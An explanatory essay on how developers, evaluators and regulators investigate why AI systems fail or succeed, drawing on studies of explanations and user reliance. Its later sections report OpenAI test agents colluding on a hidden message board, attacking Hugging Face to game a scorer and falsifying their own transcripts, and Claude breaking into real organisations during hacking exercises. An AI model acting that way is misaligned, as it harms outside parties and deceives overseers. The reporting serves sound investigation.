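# Why evaluators, developers and regulators need to know how AI systems fail and succeed

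## What does it mean to explain an AI system's behaviour?

Explaining an AI system's behaviour means finding out what caused it, for example why a chatbot gave dangerous advice or why a diagnostic program got its answers right. Developers, evaluators and regulators look for such explanations after something has gone wrong, and also before release, when they have to judge whether good test results will hold up in use. This is difficult because quite different causes can lead to the same output, whether that is a harmful answer or a passed test.

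*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him. For three months he had been replacing table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he bought online. His blood contained 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, while the upper limit of the normal range is 7.3. According to the report, he made the switch after reading on ChatGPT that bromide can replace chloride.

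ChatGPT may have given that answer for one of several reasons. The patient may have asked a general question about chemistry and received a reply that was correct for some other purpose, such as cleaning. Earlier messages in the conversation may have steered the reply. Or the model may tend to answer questions like this one without asking what the answer is for. The doctors could not tell which explanation was right because they never saw the conversation. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what can replace chloride, its reply again included bromide. It noted that context matters but gave no specific health warning and did not ask about the purpose. This lends some support to the third explanation, though the doctors did not know whether their patient had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they wrote that they would never know for certain what he had read. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT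 and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that a spokesperson for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, referred its reporter to the company's terms of use. The terms tell users not to treat the output as a substitute for professional advice, but they do not explain why ChatGPT gave the answer.

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model that could not process images on the public questions from a large chest X-ray test. On questions from the same test that it had not seen, the model outscored every leading AI model they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had picked up cues in the wording of the questions and in how the test's makers had put them together. Some of its written reasoning was indistinguishable from reasoning about a real X-ray.

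A high score on such a test may therefore come from reading the image, from guessing well based on the text, or from having seen the questions during training. To tell which, evaluators have to change the test and compare the scores. Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) did this in *The Illusion of Readiness*, using 175 questions that clinicians agreed no one could answer without the picture. GPT-5 got 66% right with the pictures and 38% without them, where blind guessing would give 20%. When the researchers also replaced all the wrong options with irrelevant ones, the score without pictures fell to 20%. So GPT-5's above-chance score without pictures had depended largely on the familiar wrong options.

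### Why there are no rules to read

Early AI programs were easier to explain. MYCIN, a 1970s research program for diagnosing blood infections, worked from rules written by hand and could list the ones that had led to a diagnosis. According to *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for research proposals issued by DARPA, the US military's research agency, such programs were also expensive to build and coped badly with the real world. Machine learning replaced them because it worked better, but the readable trace of steps was lost.

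A language model is a mathematical function whose output depends on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, developers feed it passages of text, and at each point the model computes the probability of every possible next word (strictly, the next token, which may be only part of a word). An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. After a vast number of these steps, the model can continue almost any text fluently. Developers then train it further on sample conversations, and on scores that people or other programs give its answers, so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more likely.

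Nobody writes down what the model should say about bromide. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) says that the company's researchers design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviours that emerge. Training produces a file of numbers, and an engineer can inspect every one of them and still not know why the model recommends one thing rather than another.

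An agent is a language model with software around it that lets it act. The model writes a command, for instance to open a file or a web page. The software carries out the command and adds the result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats, sometimes for hundreds of steps. A basic language model's behaviour is just its output, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, but an agent's behaviour also has to include the files it altered and the messages it sent.

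Developers give agents some instructions in plain English, usually in a "system prompt" that precedes the user's request. The model processes these instructions as more text, not as rules, and they can have odd effects. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that invented a file name when it used a tool. The cause was a line in the system prompt telling it to respond with "NO other text", although a person reading that line would find no instruction to make up file names. When the researchers removed the line, the model pointed out that the file was missing.

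### The main terms

Writers on AI use "transparency", "explainability" and "interpretability" loosely, and sometimes interchangeably. "Transparency" is best used to mean the availability of information about how developers built a system, how it works and what it did. A company could be highly transparent about a system by publishing all its weights and training documents, even if no one could explain the system's behaviour.

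An explanation is an account of what caused a system's behaviour, and one can test it by changing the supposed cause. *AI Governance Roundtable #2* (Chen, 2024), a record of a discussion in Singapore among officials, companies and academics, distinguishes openness about a whole system from the reasons behind a particular outcome. It also ties explainability to what laypeople can follow. That is a separate requirement, because how many people understand an account does not determine whether it is right about the cause.

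Karvonen and colleagues tested an explanation for an error made by Google's Gemma 3. The model had to describe a short piece of code that picks a random number using two inputs, named "max" and "min". Given 10 and 2, the code returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. The suggested explanation was that the names had misled the model, since the arithmetic does not treat the inputs as a maximum and a minimum. If so, neutral names should remove the error. When the researchers renamed the inputs "a" and "b" and left the arithmetic alone, the error went from 26 of 30 responses to 1 of 30. They used 30 responses each time because a language model normally chooses its words partly at random, so a single changed answer would be weak evidence.

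Karvonen and colleagues are cautious about how much this shows. In their evaluations, a supposed cause counts as real only if changing it moves the rate of the behaviour by at least 50 percentage points, and as refuted if the rate moves by 15 points or less. They expect many of the written explanations from their investigations to be partly wrong or to miss something important, and rely instead on the measured result of each change.

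Interpretability is the study of a model's internal computation to learn what produces its outputs. A transcript records a model's inputs, reasoning, tool use and outputs during one run. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and this text is called the chain of thought. It is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, but this is not guaranteed. When Asadi and colleagues withheld images from leading models, the models often confidently described pictures that did not exist and then reasoned from those descriptions.

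Accident investigators also look for a root cause, the condition whose removal would have prevented a failure and would prevent others like it. An experiment can fix a failure without identifying its root cause. Renaming the inputs corrects Gemma's answer about one piece of code, but the names "upper" and "lower" trigger the same error. The experiment shows that the names are a cause, but it doesn't identify the root cause, which is presumably whatever makes the model rely on suggestive names when it should work through the arithmetic.

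### Four questions about behaviour

"Why did it do that?" can thus mean several different things. The same question about animals is also ambiguous, and in 1963 the biologist Niko Tinbergen split it into four: what the behaviour is for, how it evolved, what mechanism in the animal causes it, and how it develops over the animal's life. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) applies these questions to AI, replacing development with engineering methods such as the choice of training data, and evolution with the incentives that shape the dominant models. A slightly different set of four is more useful for investigating a particular failure or success.

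*What did the system do?* Answering this requires a transcript and, for an agent, independent logs of the files, accounts and websites it accessed. The inquiry in the bromide case stopped at this question, even though it sounds like the easy one.

An explanation of a system's behaviour can identify what in the situation prompted it. The evidence comes from running the system again many times with one feature of the input changed, as in the experiment with the renamed inputs.

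To find out what inside a model produced a behaviour, an investigator needs access to the model's weights and internal activity, and has to alter parts of them to see whether the behaviour changes. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (2025) argues that editing a prompt and editing a model's internals are both causal experiments, carried out at different levels.

To explain what in training caused a behaviour, an investigator needs the training data and the records of the training process, and ideally a second model trained without the suspected cause.

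The kinds of evidence vary a good deal in reliability, and answering one question does not answer the next. We know what prompted Gemma's mistake, but Karvonen and colleagues state that their explanations are not about the model's internal computation or the training data behind the behaviour. The third and fourth questions therefore stay open even where the second has a clear answer.

Accident investigators classify causes in a similar way. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes contextual factors, such as the tools an agent has, from system factors, which are choices in design and development, and from cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a piece of information. The cognitive error comes closest in time to the harm, but arises from the other two. Suppose an agent opens a web page containing malicious text that diverts it from its task. The page is a contextual factor,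 and the lack of a filter for incoming text is a system factor. Either blocking the page or adding a filter would have prevented this accident, but the filter more plausibly addresses a root cause, because the agent will encounter other malicious pages.

The four questions are all about the system itself, but a full investigation also covers the organisation behind it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) includes organisational factors in what an incident analysis should identify. To learn why nobody noticed a fault before release, for example, investigators have to study the company, because experiments on the model can't explain it.

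### Where the demand came from

DARPA's explainable AI programme was the larger of two initiatives from 2016 and 2017 that set out the demand for explanations in terms people still cite. It opened with a call for proposals in 2016. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the briefing for prospective applicants, Gunning (2016) listed questions that a person working with an AI system would want to ask it, including "When do you succeed?", "When do you fail?" and "Why did you do that?" At the end of the programme, that person should be able to say "I know when you succeed", "I know when you fail" and "I know why you erred". Work began in May 2017. Gunning and Aha report in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* that eleven teams were building explainable systems and another was studying the psychology of explanation.

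DARPA said the programme was for end users, such as an intelligence analyst who has to decide whether to act on a system's recommendation. It therefore judged explanations by whether users were satisfied, could predict what the system would do, performed their task better and trusted the system to the right degree. It also listed finding and correcting the system's errors, as "extra credit". But the category of user was broad. DARPA's other example was a test operator trying out a new autonomous system, whom most people would now call an evaluator.

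The second initiative was the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017), a list that came out of a conference at Asilomar, California. Principle 7, "Failure Transparency", reads: "If an AI system causes harm, it should be possible to ascertain why." Under principle 8, an autonomous system involved in a judicial decision should provide an explanation that a competent human authority can audit. In January of that year, the roboticist Alan Winfield had proposed a stronger requirement in *The infrastructure of life* (2017), that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision, whether or not it did harm. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected within weeks that principles 7 and 8 were much too narrow, given how deeply AI would alter human life. Principle 7 does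 not apply, for example, to a model that scores well on the X-ray test without seeing any images, because the model has not yet harmed anybody.

Principle 7 also leaves open who should be able to ascertain the cause. There are at least five candidates:

- Developers build and train AI systems.
- Evaluators test a system or investigate its behaviour, whether they work for the developer or outside it.
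- Regulators are public bodies that make rules for AI systems and enforce them.
- End users operate a system or consult it.
- Affected people are those about whom a system decides, or whom it harms, whether or not they use it.

One person can belong to more than one group. The man who ate sodium bromide was both an end user and an affected person. In Chen's example, where a bank's system turns down a loan application, these are different people. The applicant is affected without having used the system, and the end user is whoever at the bank works with it.

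## Who needs explanations most?

The case for putting developers, evaluators and regulators (the experts, for short) ahead of users and affected people depends on four premises:

1. Experts can change a system or withdraw it, whereas a user can at most stop using it.
2. Experts can check whether an explanation is true.
3. What experts find out protects everyone, including people who never hear of the finding.
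4. A user usually needs a product that works, and does not need to know why it works.

If all four hold, limited effort and access should go to the experts first. The bromide case fits the argument well. If OpenAI's engineers had found out why ChatGPT offered bromide as a replacement for chloride, they could have changed the model for everyone who asks about salt. The patient could have done nothing with that finding about ChatGPT. He needed a warning not to eat sodium bromide.

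But a ranking of needs makes most sense if the groups need the same thing, and it is not obvious that they do.

### What explanations are for

*Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) lists eight purposes that transparency can serve, and distinguishes the audience for an explanation from whoever benefits from it. A "deployer" is the company or body that owns a system and releases it to users.

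| Audience | Purpose | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | See what works well or badly in their system, and improve it | Society broadly |
| Users | Get a sense of what the system does, and predict what it will do in new circumstances | Society broadly |
| The public | Understand the system's strengths and limits, and overcome fear of the unknown | Society broadly |
| Users | Learn why the system reached one particular decision, check it and challenge it | Society broadly |
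| Experts, perhaps regulators | Audit a decision in detail, particularly after an accident, and settle who is liable | Society broadly |
| No audience named | Monitor the system and test it against safety standards | Society broadly |
| Users | Feel comfortable enough with a decision to keep using the system | The deployer |
| Users | Do something the deployer wants, such as buying a product | The deployer |

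Users are the audience for four of the eight purposes, more than any other group, but two of those four serve the deployer. Weller cites a 1978 experiment at a library photocopier to show how easily an explanation can soothe people without informing them. Researchers who asked to jump the queue succeeded 60% of the time when they gave no reason, 94% when they added "because I'm in a rush", and 93% when they added the empty reason "because I have to make copies".

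Weller therefore requires explanations for the six purposes that benefit society to be faithful, which includes hiding no important details. Nobody has a general test for this, and Weller calls it an open problem. Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the deployer chose it from many to suit its own aims. A lender's reasons for refusing a loan and a shop's reasons for recommending a product may look much alike, and the reader can seldom tell whether they are complete.

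The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, also treats the audiences separately. Its 2021 standard on the transparency of autonomous systems, IEEE 7001, has separate scales from 0 to 5 for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. To score midway on the users' scale, a system must briefly explain its latest action when asked. Investigators instead need a recording of what happened before the accident. A robot could therefore score well for users and badly for investigators.

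### Can experts act on explanations and check them?

Developers were the main audience for explanations even before chatbots. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues, 2019) draws on interviews with about fifty people at about thirty organisations. About twenty were data scientists who did not yet use explanation methods, and the rest described how their organisations used them. The most common method scored how much each input, such as an applicant's income, had contributed to an output. The main users were machine-learning engineers, who used the scores to debug their models. Engineers were the audience in five of the eight uses the paper tabulates, and loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators were the audience in the other three. None of the eight uses involved giving the explanation to the person whose loan or review the system was judging.

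These interviews are dated, and they record who received explanations, not who needed them. The reasons the organisations gave are still informative. Explanations often clashed with what specialists knew about the subject, partly because models had picked up coincidental patterns in the data. Some explanations took too long to compute while a customer waited, and some risked exposing private data. An explanation that looks wrong is more useful to an engineer than to a customer, because it may point to a fault in the model that only the engineer can repair.

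Experts can act on what they learn, but they may choose not to. O'Shaughnessy (2023), in *Five policy uses of algorithmic transparency and explainability*, notes that when only developers use explanations, the same company produces the information, judges it, and decides what to do about it. Nobody outside can force a change, and the public may never learn that there was a problem. This is a good objection to relying on developers alone, but a weaker one to putting experts first, since outside evaluators and regulators are experts too.

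Even experts can struggle to check explanations. O'Shaughnessy reports that when two explanation methods disagree, data scientists have no reliable way to choose and tend to favour methods that match their intuition. Reading a model's chain of thought is also a weak check. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 people with university degrees fifty questions about the reasoning that two models had written while solving simple arithmetic problems. For each question, participants saw one marked sentence and chose which of four earlier sentences had influenced it, meaning that the model would have written something different there without that earlier sentence. Participants got 29% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing, and experience with AI made no difference.

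One of the problems was about a man who runs 60-metre sprints. The marked sentence was "Each sprint is 60 meters." The influential sentence was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step." Without it, the model's next sentence was the start of a plan for the calculation instead. A reader would naturally trace the marked sentence to the earlier one that restates the problem and mentions the 60 metres.

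Levy and colleagues knew the right answers because they had removed earlier sentences one at a time and rerun the models. They could do this because both models are open for anyone to run and alter. Users of the best-known commercial chatbots usually see only a summary of the chain of thought, and they cannot edit it and restart the model halfway through. The participants were not professional evaluators, so the result does not prove that professionals would do as badly. But it suggests that experts' advantage over users is the ability to experiment, and that an evaluator who can only read transcripts may do little better than an attentive user.

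### Do explanations help users catch errors?

The claim that users only need a working product would be much weaker if explanations reliably helped them notice when a system is wrong, because no product works every time. DARPA's programme aimed to provide this kind of help. Two large experiments from before chatbots became common gave disappointing results.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Everyone saw the same predictions, but only some saw the formula that produced them. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it badly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. In the first two experiments, participants who could see the formula corrected this error less than those who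 could not. The researchers suspected that the extra detail had distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, they told some participants that the apartment was unusual, and the difference essentially disappeared.

In the other experiment, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people to classify beer and book reviews or answer questions from a law-school admission test. They were helped by an AI that was about as accurate as they were. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy further. On beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. Explanations of the AI's preferred answer improved accuracy when the AI was right.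 When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy on the beer reviews and law questions but raised it on the book reviews, where most people could spot the AI's mistakes without help.

Language models explain themselves in fluent prose, which might be easier to use than a formula or highlighted words. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 308 participants, in which explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the chatbot linked to sources or its explanation contradicted itself. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) reports that people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when the reasoning was flawed, and that missing steps were the hardest flaws for them to detect.

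In a smaller experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) divided 125 high-school graduates into five groups and showed each person eight hard science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of them wrong. People who saw the AI's chain of thought accepted 75.0% of right answers, compared with 60.4% for people who saw only the answer. The two groups accepted wrong answers at almost the same rate, 54.0% with the chain of thought and 54.2% without. The chain of thought therefore helped on balance, although the abstract describes chains of thought as persuasive but not informative. One-sided arguments for the answer raised acceptance of wrong answers to 58.0%, and arguments on both sides lowered it to 46.9%. With 25 people in each group and no significance tests for these comparisons, the smaller differences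 may be due to chance.

Participants also rated how well each text helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. The one-sided arguments did best, with 83% of ratings favourable, and the chain of thought did worst, with 56.5%. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards, so they could not be a record of how the first model reached its answer. A developer who chose explanations by asking users which ones they found helpful would have picked the wrong ones here.

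The best evidence for giving users explanations comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They again used law-school admission questions, this time with explanations written by ChatGPT-5, and chose questions so that the AI was right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers scored 48.5%, and people who also saw its explanations scored 72.5%, well above the AI itself. When the AI was wrong, the first group answered correctly 27.5% of the time and the second group 47.5%. Each group had only 20 people, but the gain in overall accuracy was large and statistically significant.

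On visual puzzles, Cohen and colleagues found no such benefit. In one of their tests, 27 people saw the AI's answer and then an explanation. The answer raised their accuracy from 37.0% to 49.8%. The explanation didn't raise it further (it was 48.8% afterward) but made them more confident. A likely reason for the contrast is that readers can check a verbal argument against the question line by line, but a description of a visual pattern is harder to compare with the picture.

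In the experiments with language models, though, "explanation" mostly meant an argument for the answer. Kim and colleagues say explicitly that their explanations describe why an answer is correct, not necessarily why the model produced it. A good argument can help a law student even if it had no part in producing the model's answer. But an evaluator who wants to know whether the model will fail on next week's questions learns little from such an argument, and needs to know what caused the answer.

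### What users, builders and policymakers say they want

In *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?*, Smith, Chopra and colleagues (2026) surveyed 250 end users of generative AI, 94 builders (people who develop AI or put it into products) and 56 people who make or advise on AI policy. The survey ran between October 2025 and April 2026. Respondents lived in 27 countries, though about two thirds were in the United States or South Africa. The researchers also held a focus group with some of the end users.

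Smith and colleagues conclude that end users, builders and policymakers are "more similar than different" in their needs and goals. Asked which two aspects mattered most when they used AI tools, all three groups put accuracy and the protection of personal data at the top. But builders were more likely than end users to choose understanding how the system works, and policymakers were the most likely to choose knowing that AI had produced something. Policymakers also gave higher ratings to independent audits and information about training data, while end users gave higher ratings to sources.

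The groups differed much more in how well existing practice served them. The survey listed 13 features, among them sources, confidence levels, audits and a way to report harmful answers. On a scale from 0 to 100, end users rated the features' importance at 82 on average, builders at 84 and policymakers at 83. On average, end users reported that 47% of the features were available in the AI tool they used, compared with 65% for builders and 60% for policymakers. Only 28% of end users thought current practice met their needs very well, compared with 53% of builders and 49% of policymakers. Part of the problem is that developers publish much of their information in "system cards", technical documents about a model's tests, limits and risks. Only 29% of end users had heard of these or used them, compared with 73% of builders.

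People's priorities also changed with the task. When end users imagined asking a chatbot about a headache, 44% put a statement of what the system should not be used for among their three most useful features. Only 12% had done so for a question about the magnetic north pole. Builders who had to choose a model for a product became more interested in audits, documentation and other information about how the developer had made and tested the model. End users who have to choose a system might well become more interested in this information too.

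This survey is good evidence that end users are the worst served, at least in their own perception, but weaker evidence about who needs explanations most. Respondents could rate everything as important at no disadvantage to themselves, and the survey did not measure the harm that follows when a group goes without explanations. It also asked little about causes. In the headache scenario, the option called "explanation" was a message stating that the chatbot had reviewed medical articles and health websites, which a user has no way to verify.

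The survey does suggest that users want help judging whether a product has worked this time, as well as a product that works. Some also want someone to be answerable for it. One focus group member asked of AI companies, "Who is going to hold them responsible?" That is a demand for oversight, much of which experts would have to carry out.

### The case for putting users and affected people first

Mei, Saxon and colleagues (2023) instead put users at the centre in *Users are the North Star for AI Transparency*. In their view, transparency should ideally let people decide for themselves whether a system and its decisions deserve trust. The information must therefore be honest, understandable to the person who receives it, and relevant to behaviour that person has encountered. They focus on users partly because of an imbalance of power, since owners, developers and deployers choose what to disclose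 and how, while users have no say. A company that wants people to trust its product has a motive to reassure them, and it can also hide a problem by overwhelming them with detail.

On this view, anyone who argues that experts need explanations most is confusing the people who investigate with the people they investigate for. A hospital's pathologists see a test result before the patient does, but that does not mean the result matters more to them. Mei and colleagues accept that experts have their own uses for technical methods, such as debugging with charts of influential inputs, but doubt that it is honest to offer these charts to end users as explanations.

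*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) traces the ethical case for explaining AI to informed consent and accountability, on the grounds that people should understand the reasoning behind information they will use to make a decision. They need this understanding even when the product is reliable, because the decision is theirs. But a fluent explanation does not make consent informed if it misrepresents how the system reached its answer. Someone has to test the explanation first, and users rarely can.

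The argument for experts is weakest in the case of affected people. Suppose a bank's system turns down a loan applicant because her file shows a debt she has already paid off. Evaluators might study thousands of the system's decisions and find it accurate and fair, but its reliability for other people does not help her. She may be the only person who knows the debt is gone, and she can use this knowledge only if the bank tells her that the debt counted against her. Unlike the man who asked about salt, she can act on the explanation.

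Lawmakers recognised this need long before modern AI. Under the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and the rules that implement it, a lender that refuses credit must give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it considered. The rules advise that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. O'Shaughnessy recounts that the law was meant to let people correct errors or improve their credit, and to discourage discrimination by making lenders account for their decisions. In 2022 the US consumer finance regulator added that a lender could not excuse itself by saying its technology was too complicated to understand. People disagree about how well the law works. An officer at one lender said it forces developers to ask whether they would be comfortable telling the world what their model relies on. Some analysts find that the notices lenders send rarely give consumers anything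 they can act on.

The European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions about them, and to contest those decisions. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice applied this to a customer in Austria who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that providing a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. The company that ran the check could test such an explanation by changing the data and running the check again.

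Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions in which a human also takes part. If a deployer relies on certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly significant effects, a person who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation. The deployer must describe the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. Neither this right nor the one in the GDPR would probably cover the man who ate sodium bromide, because a chatbot's advice is not a decision that someone else makes about him.

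### How much of the ranking survives

Experts have the greatest need for tested accounts of what in a model or its training causes a failure, because they are the ones who can run the tests and, if they have the authority, correct the fault for everyone. The experiments give little reason to think that giving these accounts directly to users would make them safer. Users are better served by sources, arguments they can check against the question, and warnings about unusual cases, all of which developers can provide before anyone understands the model.

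No study here measures need in a way that would settle whether experts need explanations most, and a refused loan applicant needs reasons that an engineer cannot use on her behalf. There is still a case for doing the experts' work first. A bank can give her accurate reasons only if it knows which factors drive the system's decisions, and for a complex model someone with the right access has to establish that by experiment. If only the bank runs the experiment, she has to take its word for the result, so a regulator, a court or an independent evaluator must be able to repeat it.

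## What does it take to explain a failure?

To explain a failure, an investigator needs a list of possible causes and enough evidence to choose between them. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* groups possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and subdivides each group. System factors include the training data and feedback, the training method, the system prompt, and the software around the model. Contextual factors include the task definition, the agent's tools, and the information it can access.

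To tell these causes apart, investigators need logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools. One example in the paper is a customer support agent that normally looks up a customer's past orders before giving advice, but sometimes gives only generic advice. Someone who saw only the advice might blame the model. The activity log would show that the lookup had failed, and information about the order database would show the reason, a limit on how often the agent can query it. The system's documentation would show whether the developer had told the agent what to do when a lookup fails, and if not, the missing instruction would also be a system factor.

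Public databases of AI incidents rarely contain the records needed to explain a failure, because reporting is voluntary and companies regard some records, such as chains of thought, as sensitive. Even the developer's own records may not be enough. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company could say only that several changes to training, which had each looked beneficial, might together have caused the problem.

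Two investigations in 2026, one of OpenAI's agents and one of Anthropic's models, had much better evidence than any public database provides.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program and retrieve a secret piece of data, the "flag", as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to isolate them from one another. But about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

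Three outside researchers investigated. Two came from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, list the seven questions they agreed on with OpenAI:

1. Which models took part, and were they in use inside the company, only on test, or unsuitable for release?
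2. What prompts and instructions did the agents have?
3. What were their key actions, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they actively hide what they were doing?
6. Did separate copies of a model work together to a significant degree, and how?
7. Did the test itself contribute to the behaviour?

OpenAI asked for the seventh question. The investigators spent six days at the company over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the full chain of thought. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. OpenAI also had the right to redact non-public information from their report.

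The investigators traced the trouble to a flaw in the test. ExploitGym requires an agent to break into a program through one particular vulnerability, but its developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs cannot be broken into that way. They included these programs unintentionally, because it is hard to tell in advance whether a vulnerability is usable. An agent with an impossible task could score only by cheating. Many such agents looked for ways to cheat and came across each other in the process.

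Within hours, the agents had worked out what the flags were without breaking into anything, and they could have submitted them for perfect scores. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the flags. They therefore put enormous effort into getting past a check that OpenAI had not set up, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning how the scoring worked. Of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour when the most agents joined, 97 mentioned access to the scorer or information about it as a reason, and for about 60 it was the main reason. An AI model made these counts from the transcripts, and the investigators did not have time to check them carefully.

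In their chains of thought, the agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. One agent noted this, added that the task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, and concluded, "We should continue." Between three and six agents considered alerting a human, but none did.

Under the incident framework, the impossible tasks and the shared software through which the agents found one another are contextual factors. The mistaken expectation about the scorer is a cognitive error. Training may also have been a system factor. One researcher said that OpenAI had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they accepted assignments from other agents on the message board. The investigators could not follow this up because training was outside the scope they had agreed with OpenAI.

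### What the investigation could not establish

This account is detailed and plausible, but nobody has tested it by changing the supposed cause. The obvious experiment would be to run the same agents again, either with only solvable tasks or after telling them how OpenAI would score them. The investigators could not do this because about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI deactivated, encrypted and closed even to its own researchers after the incident. That was a sensible precaution with a model that had just attacked another company.

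The investigators also lacked a comparison group. Nearly all their transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so they could not see how these differed from agents that had impossible tasks but never joined. There were probably many of those. If 30 to 40% of tens of thousands of agents had impossible tasks, that is far more than the 1,200 that used the board. Agents may usually have started looking for a way to cheat because their task was impossible, but that can't be the whole explanation.

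The investigation did not cover three further questions: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. There was some evidence of a pattern. OpenAI said in a conference talk that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, and several researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models generally tended to create them. As for whether the agents would have done worse, their plans ended early on 12 July, when a large share of them stopped running at the same moment, including all those that had done most to coordinate the attack. The investigators don't know why they stopped.

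### How far can investigators trust transcripts?

An investigator has to know which transcripts are missing. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators checked this selection by picking random messages from the message board and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one, but they usually couldn't find it. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger scale and estimated that the set covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, found with a simple search for any use of the message board. This time the investigators traced 99 of 100 random messages to an agent in their collection.

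The larger collection changed the findings. After the second visit, the investigators were still very unsure how sophisticated the agents' coordination had been. On the third visit, they could follow individual projects from one agent to the next. They also found that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed.

At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contained false entries about what an agent had done. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not people. But the count is probably too low, because the search missed at least one case the investigators already knew about. Subtler falsification would be designed to be harder to find, so independent logs that the agent cannot alter are essential.

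Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens each, far more than three people could read in six days. The investigators handed most of the reading to agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. But one agent overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and the investigators did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

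The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents whose transcripts they read. One agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's files under a harmless-sounding description. The analyst that summarised the episode did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators had another analyst review the case, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents on the message board had approved it.

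GPT-5.6 Sol also had a conflict of interest, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying in its analysis, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. They think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI. The errors matter most for the findings about motives, which depend heavily on how an AI model interpreted the chains of thought. The findings about the main events are more reliable, because messages, transcripts and Hugging Face's own account can be checked against one another.

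### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

OpenAI's disclosure of the break-in prompted Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude might have had internet access. In three incidents, Claude had broken into the systems of real organisations while working on "capture-the-flag" exercises. In these exercises, as in ExploitGym, the model has to break into a system and retrieve a flag.

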